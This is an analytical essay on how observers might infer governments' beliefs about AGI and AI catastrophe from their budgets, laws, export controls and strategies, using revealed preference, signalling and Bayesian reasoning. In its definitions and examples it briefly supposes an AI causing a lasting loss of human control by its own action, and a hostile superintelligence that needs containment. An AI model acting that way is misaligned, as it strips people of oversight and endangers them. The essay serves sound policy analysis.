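# Inferring what governments believe about advanced AI from their budgets, laws and strategies

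## The question and the records that bear on it

Governments spend money on advanced artificial intelligence, legislate about it, publish plans for it and restrict its export. For several years, researchers and commentators have tried to infer from these actions what governments expect the technology to become. They borrow from economics the idea that choices can reveal beliefs. Most of their material comes from the United States and China, with some from the European Union and the United Kingdom.

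The United States in 2026 shows why someone might try to infer a government's beliefs from its actions. In September, President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Three months earlier, his Commerce Department had used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) recounts. The statement and the controls may be consistent, since the controls concerned hacking, and a person can worry about hacking without believing that AI will destroy humanity. If they do conflict, either could reflect the real view and the other could be an aberration.

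The question is whether governments act as though they expect something different from what their officials say about human-level AI and AI catastrophe, and how far actions can show what an institution believes.

Many people already act on guesses about what governments believe about advanced AI. A rival state that thinks Washington privately expects a breakthrough has a reason to start its own crash programme. Levin and Maas (2020) warn in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that states might do so pre-emptively, reasoning that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side". AI companies have to guess which models an administration will let them sell. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes an industry without clear rules, in which firms can end up "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". Citizens have less information than rival states or AI companies. A voter who hears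 that the danger from AI is a hoax would want to know whether the officials who see the government's test results plan as if the danger weren't real.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. A system would qualify if it could keep a company's accounts, argue the company's case in court and redesign its product, all as well as good professionals do. Skill at translation alone would not be enough, however great. Official texts often use the term more loosely.

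Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental work. Chess engines don't qualify, because they exceed people only at chess. In Washington the word now has a second meaning, because on 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By December some agencies had still not switched, and the White House had used the new label for a children's competition (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A federal notice about "SI" may therefore concern ordinary software, so counting how often the word appears doesn't show what the government expects from AI.

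A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests such models. Fortune (2026) describes CAISI as the Trump administration's renamed version of the US AI Safety Institute, which was founded under President Joe Biden. It also reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in which the companies agreed to let it evaluate some models before release.

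Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through misuse or by its own action. For example, a chatbot could cause mass death by helping someone build and release an engineered virus. The term excludes smaller harms, such as a chatbot's mistakes on a tax return.

### Four beliefs that come apart

People often ask whether a government "takes AGI seriously", a phrase that covers at least four beliefs: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it would decide the balance of power between states, and that it could be catastrophic. A government that believes AGI is near must also believe it is possible, but otherwise it can hold any of these beliefs and reject the rest.

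In 2020, Levin and Maas found that China and the United States had a long-term strategic interest in AI but concentrated on systems below human level, with little sign that either feared being surprised by the other. Officials in that position can believe that AGI is possible but not near, and so budget nothing for it.

Whether AGI arriving soon would give one country a decisive advantage depends on how easily others could copy it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) summarises their case as holding that, if superintelligence is achievable, the technology will also be hard to copy quickly. An official who thought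 superintelligence achievable but doubted that it would be hard to copy would expect AGI soon but no lasting dominance for anyone. An official could just as coherently believe that AGI is thirty years away and that it still justifies a long campaign to hold back a rival's chip industry.

People tend to hold these beliefs together. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread together in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: "short timelines" (AGI is imminent), "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever gets there first will dominate for good). A government may support chip controls without accepting all three ideas, though their shared history makes it easy to assume otherwise.

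The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is the easiest to separate from a government's other beliefs about advanced AI. Trump's September posts flatly denied that danger and claimed that only China gains from resistance to AI, so a leader can treat AI as central to great-power rivalry and still think the doomsday talk absurd. Officials worried that a skilled attacker might use the models the Commerce Department restricted in June to find and exploit software flaws. A government could fear a tool like that, or a worse one, and still think AGI a fantasy.

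### Who writes the records, and who can stop them

Most of the evidence comes from six kinds of record. How much weight each deserves depends on who produces it, who can block it and what the consequences of an error are.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can block it | What it costs to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Speechwriters and advisers, or a leader alone with a phone | Hardly anyone outside the leader's office | Embarrassment |
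| Strategies | Officials from several departments | Any department that refuses to agree to the text; a new government can drop it | Little, unless money or deadlines follow |
| Laws | Legislators, or ministries that draft bills for them | Legislative chambers, courts, in some countries a president | Years of misplaced duties on firms, and a slow repeal |
| Budgets | Finance ministries and spending departments | The legislature | Money that other programmes needed |
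| Forecasts | Economists in finance ministries, central banks and independent fiscal offices | Usually only the heads of those bodies | Tax and borrowing plans that miss, and a visible bad record |
| Export controls | Trade and security officials; in the US, the Commerce Department | Other departments, courts, the legislature | Lost sales, retaliation, and a foreign competitor that fills the gap |

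The "who can block it" column matters because a policy can reflect the limits of a government's power as well as its beliefs. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and goes on to set up a voluntary government review of frontier models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt. The review may therefore be voluntary because of the limits of presidential power, however worried the administration was.

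Strategies have the opposite weakness, because almost nothing stops a government from announcing one. America's AI Action Plan, published in 2025, contains 103 recommendations. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that a majority had made progress by late August 2026, even on a strict measure that required public verification. But the steps agencies took ranged from executive actions and new standards to requests for information, and a request for information commits the government to little.

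A government can impose export controls far faster than it can pass a law or a budget. According to Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick alone signed the letter that led to the removal of Anthropic's models, while the treasury secretary and the national cyber director clashed over how the administration should respond to advanced AI. Because the measure had real drawbacks, it is better evidence of belief than a speech, but it remains unclear whose belief it reflects.

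### A vocabulary for reading conduct

Revealed preference is the method of working out what people want or expect from what they choose rather than what they say. A neighbour who predicts a dry day but takes an umbrella may expect rain, or may think rain unlikely but want to protect an expensive suit. Economists call this an identification problem, because many pairs of belief and goal could explain the same choice. Similarly, a government that restricts chip exports may expect AGI within five years, or it may expect only better missiles and care enough about those to impose the restrictions.

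Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice and binds no one, so people can send it whether or not they believe it. Most compliments to a host about dinner are cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not hold the belief it suggests. For example, a farmer who harvests a week early and accepts a smaller crop very likely expects a storm.

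We can put a number on "very likely" with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the neighbour takes the umbrella on 80% of the days when they expect rain and on 20% of the days when they do not. Seeing them with the umbrella then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favour of "expects rain". If the neighbour takes it every day, the ratio is 1 and the umbrella is no evidence either way, however much it cost. Likewise, a defence ministry's purchase of more computers is no evidence of its view of AI if it would have bought them under any view.

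Speakers may also engage in strategic invocation or dismissal, which means stressing or playing down AI risk because it serves another aim, whatever they believe. Two speakers who disagree in public may therefore privately agree about the risk. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists attractions of the AI boom for Trump that have no bearing on how dangerous AI is, including a rising stock market and a race with China that America is winning. Talk of AGI can be just as convenient. The AI Now Institute argues that the air of inevitability around AGI "gives governments an excuse to sit on their hands".

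Decoupling is the gap between an organisation's formal commitments and its daily work. An office that posts a fire-drill policy but never holds drills is decoupled, even if nobody there is lying.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of reading governments this way dates back at least to Levin and Maas, who asked how outsiders could tell when AGI was "a 'Manhattan Project' away". Their answer starts from the idea of a runway, a stage of research at which scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and broken the remaining work into well-defined engineering problems. Before that stage, extra money does little to speed up progress. A US government that had spent 40% of national income on nuclear weapons in 1932 would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Once research reaches the runway, a state can speed it up by spending more. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each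 took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when the paper was written.

Outsiders who cannot see classified research can still observe what governments do. If a government abruptly makes its AI policy more nationalistic, or puts opaque funding into new partnerships with private companies, Levin and Maas count that as possible evidence that it thinks it has reached the runway. Observers should then ask, "What do they know that we don't?" The paper also treats a lack of signs as evidence. In 2020 there was no sign of a giant state project, not even a persistent rumour, so governments presumably did not believe they were on the runway.

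The inference is reasonable, but the paper contains the best reasons for caution about it. If states may sprint because they fear that a rival will, an abrupt change of policy can come from a guess about the rival rather than private knowledge of the science. States also misjudge what is feasible. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme that Levin and Maas describe as a pursuit of what people would now call AGI, decades before the field was ready. Such conduct is evidence of what officials believed, but not that they were right.

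In the forum post *Why don't governments seem to mind*, Gooen (2021) noted that several companies openly said they were trying to build AGI, and that governments treated them like any other exciting technology business. Governments would have reacted differently to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. Gooen guessed that officials took the AGI claims for marketing. Commenters suggested that officials were incompetent, or that they expected AGI to arrive gradually without leaving any single firm dominant. One reply compared AGI with plans for Mars colonies and fusion power, which had also drawn little government reaction. That comparison weakens the inference considerably, because if governments react little to most ambitious corporate promises, their weak reaction to this one shows little about their view of AGI in particular. In a later exchange, some writers took the absence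 of drastic action as proof that the US government did not understand what was coming. Others answered that "the government" is too large and divided to know or not know such a thing.

The American government has taken many actions since then, and there are three competing views of governments' conduct. The first is that it shows they do not expect AGI. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* presents the case for looser chip controls alongside the judgement that Trump's adviser David Sacks "clearly does not believe" transformative AI will come soon. The second is that governments take the technology more seriously than they say. Those who hold this view point to the spring of 2026, when the administration revived pre-release model reviews, which Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted its own officials had once mocked. The third is that conduct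 mostly reflects interests and procedure. The Rhodium Group reads the loosened chip rules partly as an admission that Chinese economic pressure works, and a comment on Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the June controls to a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

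## What a single choice can show about a belief

Anyone who says that a government's conduct shows whether it expects AGI is inferring a belief from an act. That inference is difficult for several reasons, even when the actor is one clear-headed person. For now, we can treat a government as such a person, with one set of goals and expectations, who always picks the option that best serves those goals. Real governments consist of many people who disagree, which makes the inference harder still.

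### From choices to a probability

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study what people want without asking them. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes how a researcher observes one person's purchases as prices and income change, then uses the pattern to narrow down what that person would buy at prices not yet observed. The method works only if the person's choices are consistent. Economists often define consistency by the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* states that under this axiom, someone who has chosen x when y was available cannot, on another occasion, choose y when x is available. For example, a shopper who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday violates the axiom.

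Samuelson's shopper knows what tea tastes like. An official who restricts chip exports doesn't know what AI will turn into, so the choice reflects a guess as well as a goal. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with choices of this kind in 1954. Savage imagined a person ranking actions whose results depend on how the world turns out (in the jargon, on the "state"). If the person can rank every pair of actions, and the ranking obeys certain rules of consistency, then the person behaves as if they had given each state s a probability P(s) and each result a utility u, and preferred the action f with the highest value of

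sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s)).

For someone who wants to know whether Washington expects AGI, this looks like the perfect tool. Watch enough choices, and the probability drops out.

However, researchers rarely see one person choose under many different conditions, which is why Manski calls Samuelson's idea "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal". Savage's version needs even more observations. Savage's rules also don't limit which probabilities a person holds, so a government could follow all of them and still be certain that AGI will arrive within days.

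A more serious problem is that Savage's theorem gives a single probability only if we assume that a given outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, each state s needs its own utility, u_s, and the person's choices depend only on the product of P(s) and u_s. If we make one state ten times as probable relative to the others and divide the utility of everything that happens in it by ten, every choice stays the same.

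Suppose a treasury building a disaster reserve is just willing to give up 2 cents in worlds without an AI catastrophe to have one more dollar in worlds with one. The probability of catastrophe we can infer from this choice depends on how useful the extra dollar would be if the catastrophe happened.

| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe, compared with a dollar in a world without one | Probability of catastrophe that would explain the trade |
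|---|---|
| Five times as much, because relief is desperately short | About 0.4% |
| The same | About 2% |
| A tenth as much, because there is little left to buy | About 17% |
| Nothing, because nobody is left | None: the treasury would refuse the trade at any probability |

The last row matters because human extinction is one of the outcomes people fear from AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that investors presumably place no value on payouts after human extinction. A government that holds no reserve for extinction may therefore consider it impossible or quite likely. Its spending on prevention is more informative, because prevention is useful before the disaster.

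In another criticism of revealed preference, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked whether consistency of choice means much when the observer ignores motives. In his best-known example, a guest politely leaves the last apple on the table but would happily take one if there were two. A researcher who records only the choices will conclude that the guest is irrational or has changed their mind about apples, when the guest likes apples and was being polite. Similarly, a government might sign a declaration on AI risk when twenty others have signed and refuse when it would be the only signatory, even though its view of AI is the same in both cases.

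### One decision, many beliefs

Manski illustrates the identification problem with the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment. One player, the proposer, receives some money, say $100, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness.

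Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two goals with three expectations about what the other player will accept. A selfish proposer who thinks that even a tiny offer has a 50% chance of being accepted, rising to 100% at half the money, offers $25. Selfish and fair-minded proposers who think that tiny offers will almost certainly be rejected both offer $50. Four of the six types offer $50, so an experimenter who sees only that offer cannot tell whether fairness or fear of rejection produced it.

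A similar exercise works for a government. Suppose it funds an AI safety programme whenever

p × r × V ≥ c,

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the programme would remove, V is the loss if the catastrophe happens and c is the programme's cost. Let V be $10 trillion and c be $800 million.

| Government | p | r | p × r × V | Does it fund the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
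| Frightened of AI, doubtful about the programme | 0.1 | 0.001 | $1 billion | Yes |
| Calm about AI, confident in the programme | 0.001 | 0.1 | $1 billion | Yes |
| Frightened of AI, sure the programme is nearly useless | 0.1 | 0.0005 | $500 million | No |

The two governments that pay differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates of the danger. The government that refuses to pay is 100 times as worried as the calmer of those two, so an observer who equates spending with fear would wrongly rank the calmer one as more worried.

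The decision to pay still sets a minimum for p. Rearranging the formula gives p ≥ c / (r × V). If the programme might remove the whole risk, the government need only believe that p is at least 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500, so an observer learns little. But if engineers can show that no programme of this type would remove more than 1% of the risk, and the government knows this, it must believe that p is at least 0.008, or 1 in 125. An observer can therefore infer more from a policy's budget by also knowing what the policy can achieve.

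V is uncertain as well, since a government may count only harm to its own citizens, or only harm before the next election. But V drops out if a government pays for a pandemic programme and turns down an AI programme at the same price, and the two disasters would do about as much harm. The government must then think that AI catastrophe is less likely, or harder to prevent.

The formula also assumes that a government cares only about average losses, but people who dislike risk care more about the worst case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk humanity should accept in exchange for faster growth and finds the answer "extremely sensitive" to how much people dislike risk. Two governments could therefore agree on every number in the table and still make different decisions because one dislikes risk more. The study also concludes that society spends far too little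 on AI safety, even under conservative assumptions. If that is right, some small safety budgets are mistakes, and an observer who treats them as considered judgements will underestimate how worried those governments are.

Economists usually avoid the identification problem by assuming that decision makers have correct expectations, so only their goals remain to be inferred. Manski thinks this assumption is often wildly implausible and gives the example of students choosing whether to go to college. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what college will earn them, an economist who assumes they take ability into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the earnings.

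The same error is common in commentary on AI policy. A writer who is sure that AGI is close, and assumes that officials have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, will read a small safety budget as recklessness, but the officials may not expect AGI. To avoid this error, Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. This works less well for governments than for students, because an official who gives a number in public has many reasons to distort it.

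### When an act separates believers from doubters

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an act is informative even though the actor might want to mislead. In Spence's example, an employer can't distinguish between two groups of applicants, one whose members are each worth 1 to the employer and one whose members are each worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the more productive group y/2 and the other group y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

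A less productive worker stays out of college if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. A more productive worker goes if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and a diploma would be no evidence of productivity, however expensive it was.

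The difference between what an act would cost a government that believes in AGI and what it would cost one that doubts it matters more as evidence than the act's price. Suppose a government spends $5 billion on data centres that it could sell to ordinary businesses for $4.5 billion if AGI never came. A doubter would risk only $500 million, and might do so for better weather forecasts. Suppose another government spends $1 billion on a bunker designed to contain a hostile superintelligence. A doubter would get nothing for that money, so the bunker is much better evidence of belief than the data centres, even though it costs a fifth as much.

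Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea of costly signals to relations between states and distinguished two types. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment that will hurt them if they break it, for example because voters will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. Fearon admits that this logic fails in some real cases and that it is a puzzle why.

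*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more types of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs fall due at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping the promise. Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found signals with each type of cost. Small sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal no more credible than a free one, but large ones made it more credible. Reducible costs improved credibility even when small.

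CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, matched these types to AI policy in 2023. Public commitments to test AI models tie a government's hands. Licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities sink costs. Accounting tools for the chips in data centres create instalment costs, and investments in more interpretable models are reducible costs. The classification is useful, but it concerns intentions, and inferring a belief about technology takes a further step. A licensing law shows that a government intends to police AI companies, but not whether officials fear an engineered virus or biased hiring software.

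Expectations about AGI can also change how large a cost seems to a government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One obstacle is that if AI makes the economy grow enormously, sums that seem huge today may seem trivial later, so a promise backed by money becomes less convincing. The same effect could help an outsider infer what a government believes. A government that expects explosive growth should expect to repay long-term debt easily, while one that doubts it would expect the same debt to be ruinous. Heavy borrowing that only AI-driven growth could justify would therefore be unusually good evidence that a government expects such growth.

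Before Spence and Fearon, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked which kinds of conduct a state can fake. He separated signals, which take little effort to send and so are easy to fake, from indices, which Snyder describes in *Robert Jervis* as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Spence borrowed both words but used them a little differently. For him, a signal is anything an applicant can change, even at great expense, and an index is something the applicant can't choose, such as age.

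Jervis's version is more useful for studying governments because it focuses on what they do when they aren't addressing anyone. Suppose an intelligence agency quietly forbids its staff to connect AI agents to its networks. The agency gains nothing abroad from the rule if nobody there knows about it, so the rule probably reflects what its security officers think of the agents. But once outsiders start watching for such rules, a government can adopt them for show.

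### How much to change one's mind

An observer who has judged how well an act separates believers from doubters can calculate how far to change their mind. The rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a trial in which CIA analysts applied the rule to foreign governments. The analysts estimated only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a machine multiplied the prior odds by that ratio to get the posterior odds. If an analyst assigns a ratio of 2 to the news that troops have moved to a border, the odds of war double.

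Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a government expects AGI within five years. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises them to about 0.64, which is a probability of 0.39. Evidence with a ratio of 6 raises them to about 2.57, a probability of 0.72.

Suppose 90% of governments that expect AGI within five years would restrict chip exports, and 60% of other governments would do the same for ordinary military reasons. Seeing export controls would then multiply the odds that a government expects AGI within five years by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Suppose also that 30% of governments that expect AGI so soon would write a secret plan for the week after it arrives, but only 5% of the others would. Finding such a plan would multiply the odds by 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, so it would be much stronger evidence than export controls, even though most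 governments that expect AGI so soon would never write one.

The same invented figures apply to inaction. If the government has no export controls, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the observer's probability falls from 0.3 to about 0.10. If the observer can be sure that there is no secret plan, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74, and the probability falls only to 0.24. When nearly every believer and many doubters would take an act, its absence is strong evidence against belief, while its presence is only weak evidence for it.

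Counting the same evidence twice can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a government announces export controls in a speech, signs the order, hires inspectors and asks the legislature to pay them. An observer who gives each step a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplies the ratios will raise a probability of 0.3 to 0.68. But the last three steps follow almost automatically from the decision to impose controls, so the observer should stop near 0.39. Zlotnick found a similar problem in the run-up to invasions. After months of threats and military alerts, an analyst who had already concluded that a large country was at least bullying its neighbour would expect troops on the border whether or not an invasion was coming, so the ratio for the troops would be about 1.

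Evidence of what a government believes also weakens over time. Zlotnick points out that the Soviet Union's assurances in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was defensive could describe only its policy at the time, since governments reconsider. Patell and Guest add that staff turnover and the prospect of great power can both change what a state wants. An export control from 2022 is therefore weaker evidence of what a government expects in 2026 than of what it expected when it acted.

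Observers' biases also affect the ratios they assign. Zlotnick notes that analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba found it hard to believe refugees who reported seeing them. Yarhi-Milo argues more generally that observers' biases, and the interests of the organisations they work for, influence which acts they treat as credible signs of an adversary's intentions. Someone who considers AGI absurd will tend to find reasons to distrust a leaked plan for it. Observers can partly guard against this by writing down the two percentages before looking at the record.

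### What bond prices add

Economists have tried to infer beliefs about AI from the behaviour of investors as well. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish started from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If investors expected AI to bring either great wealth or extinction, they would save less, borrowers would have to offer more, and real rates would rise. A simplified version of the theory is

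real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points. One extra percentage point in the yearly chance of extinction raises it by about one.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong about it. Their formula has its own identification problem, since high rates could mean that investors expect AI to go either very well or very badly. Low rates are more informative because they are evidence against both expectations.

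Critics replied that nobody would get rich by correcting the market. A trader who buys an underpriced share can profit once others notice, but a bet on AGI ties up money until AGI arrives, when the investor will be either dead or too rich to need the profit. Investors who expect AGI would do better to spend more now, but no single person can spend enough to move a whole economy's interest rate. One commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, observed that no financial firm will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. These arguments are a good reason to doubt that low rates reflect a careful judgement about AGI. They are weaker if other investors might change their minds before AGI arrives, because anyone who had bet on higher rates could then collect while money still mattered.

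Andrews and Farboodi have since studied how US government bond yields changed around the release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, at some maturities by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point, and the drop lasted about six weeks. The drops were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They still appeared when the researchers left out any one, two or three releases and when they controlled for other economic news.

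According to the theory of Chow and colleagues, yields should have risen instead, at least if better AI meant more growth or more danger. Using a simple model with γ equal to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release went with a fall of about 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth, or alternatively a fall of about 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an age of limitless plenty. It seems odd that an impressive new model would make investors expect slower growth, so other economists have proposed different mechanisms. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of their income and want safe bonds. Or, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests, growth from AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. In either case, yields could fall even while investors expected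 more growth.

Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), split the releases by whether anyone could download the model. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. Investors in government bonds seem to react to news about AI, but it remains unclear what they expect AI to do.

These conditions are more favourable than those for studying governments. A bond promises a fixed sum on a fixed date, and people trade it every day, so researchers can compare its price just before and just after a piece of news. They have 30 release dates to compare with hundreds of ordinary days. A price also gives a number, while a government's yes or no gives only a minimum or a maximum. Andrews and Farboodi can also work around the problem of payouts that nobody would value. If two assets pay out on the same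 date, extinction before then would make both worthless, so a change in the ratio of their prices must come from something other than the chance of extinction.

A government restricts a particular chip once, in circumstances that never recur and for both military and commercial reasons, and there is no otherwise identical government to compare it with. If economists with 30 events and daily prices can't agree on whether investors have become more or less hopeful about growth, nobody should derive a precise AGI timeline from a single export rule.

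### Three questions for any act

Once an observer has settled which belief about AI is in question, there are three things to ask.

1. What would the act have cost a government that didn't hold the belief? Subtract whatever such a government would have gained anyway, like the resale value of the data centres. A large budget with a large side benefit may have cost a doubter almost nothing.
2. Which other motives would have produced the same act? These include trade, ordinary defence, party politics and a grudge against a company. The observer should estimate how often a government with only those motives would have done the same, because that figure is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio.
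3. What would inaction have looked like? If believers and doubters would both have left the same empty record, the absence of an act shows nothing. If nearly every believer would have acted, and in public, the absence may be the strongest evidence available.

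## Why a government's choices may match no one's belief

A government's ministers, officials and legislators hold different views about AI and have to combine them into a single budget, law or export rule. The way they do this can produce a choice that doesn't reflect the majority's view of AGI, and occasionally one that nobody involved wanted.

### Three officials and a vote

Suppose three officials must decide whether to fund a programme to prepare their country for AGI. They agree that the money is justified only if AGI will arrive within five years and spending now would help.

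| Official | AGI within five years? | Would spending help? | So spend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three officials reason correctly, and they refuse the money by two votes to one. B expects AGI within five years but votes against the programme because B thinks it is useless. C thinks the programme would work but votes against it because C doesn't expect AGI that soon. An outsider who sees only the refusal may conclude that this government doesn't expect AGI within five years, even though two of the three officials do.

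List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only a minority accepts both points and so holds the defendant liable. The outcome depends on which questions the group votes on. If the officials in our example had voted on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third, they would have funded the programme.

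With three questions, a group can even make a choice that all its members oppose. In an example from List and Pettit, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work and most think they can bear the loss of pay. But each worker answers no to one of the three questions, so they all oppose the purchase. If the majority answer to each question decides, they will buy the guard anyway. A cabinet that worked this way could launch an AGI programme against the judgement of every minister in it.

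The dilemma can also make a government look more convinced than it is. List and Pettit point out that it arises when any one of several reasons would be enough to justify a decision. Suppose each of three officials will vote to restrict chip exports if AGI is near or if the chips would strengthen a rival's army. A believes only that AGI is near, B believes only that the chips would strengthen the army, and C believes neither. The restrictions pass by two votes to one, although two of the three officials reject each reason.

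If three officials answered the first two questions in the table by tossing coins, they would produce the dilemma in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9%. With a very large number of officials, the figure approaches 25%. Real views are less random, and List and Pettit describe a condition under which the problem disappears. Suppose an odd number of officials can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. Majority votes will then match the views of the person in the middle. Officials might line up like this if those who expect AGI soonest also have the most faith in public spending, but B and C don't fit that pattern.

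List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee complete and logically coherent group judgements if it accepts every combination of coherent individual views, gives all members equal weight and treats all questions alike. A government therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. If a president decides alone, the members don't have equal weight, and the decision reflects one person's beliefs. A committee that publishes only what all its members accept gives up completeness, so its strategy may leave out AGI even if most members expect it.

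### Who moves the pieces

The political scientist Graham Allison studied a similar problem in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) compares foreign policy to a chess game in which an observer sees the moves on a screen but not who makes them. At first, the observer will assume that one player is following a plan. After several games, though, the moves may look more like the work of separate organisations, each following its own routines, or of several players bargaining over every move.

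Allison described three models of government action, each of which supports a different inference from the same act. In the rational policy model, a nation that acted must have had a goal that the act served. In the organisational process model, the best explanation of what a government does today is what its organisations did yesterday. In the bureaucratic politics model, the act results from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

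Suppose a defence ministry doubles its order for AI chips. Under the rational policy model, it did so because it expects AI to matter more in war. Under the organisational process model, it may have done so because it replaces its computers every five years and a large batch is now due. Under the bureaucratic politics model, the air force may have demanded the chips in return for accepting fewer aircraft. Only the first explanation involves a new belief about AI.

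Allison gives a real example of this ambiguity from the 1960s, when American observers wondered why the Soviet Union was building missile defences while its relations with the United States were improving. They looked for a single Soviet aim that would explain both. Allison thought the defences were probably the work of one organisation, the PVO, which had the budget and the priorities to keep building them.

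Routine and rivalry between agencies can also delay a government's response, making it seem less concerned than it is. By early October 1962 some CIA analysts suspected that there were missiles in western Cuba, and the agency's director, John McCone, was convinced. On 4 October a committee decided to send a spy plane over the area, but no plane completed the flight until 14 October. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky alternatives, while the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly.

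The blockade depended partly on a mistake. Kennedy initially favoured an air strike limited to the missiles. The Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile, so it reported that such a strike couldn't be relied on. Civilian experts later found that moving them would take six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, which his brother, his defence secretary and his speechwriter all supported. Allison sums up the general point as "Action does not presuppose intention", meaning that officials with different aims can together produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

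Allison also argues that an official's job often predicts their position: "where you stand depends on where you sit". The 2026 clash between the US treasury secretary and the national cyber director over advanced AI may therefore reflect their jobs as well as their forecasts.

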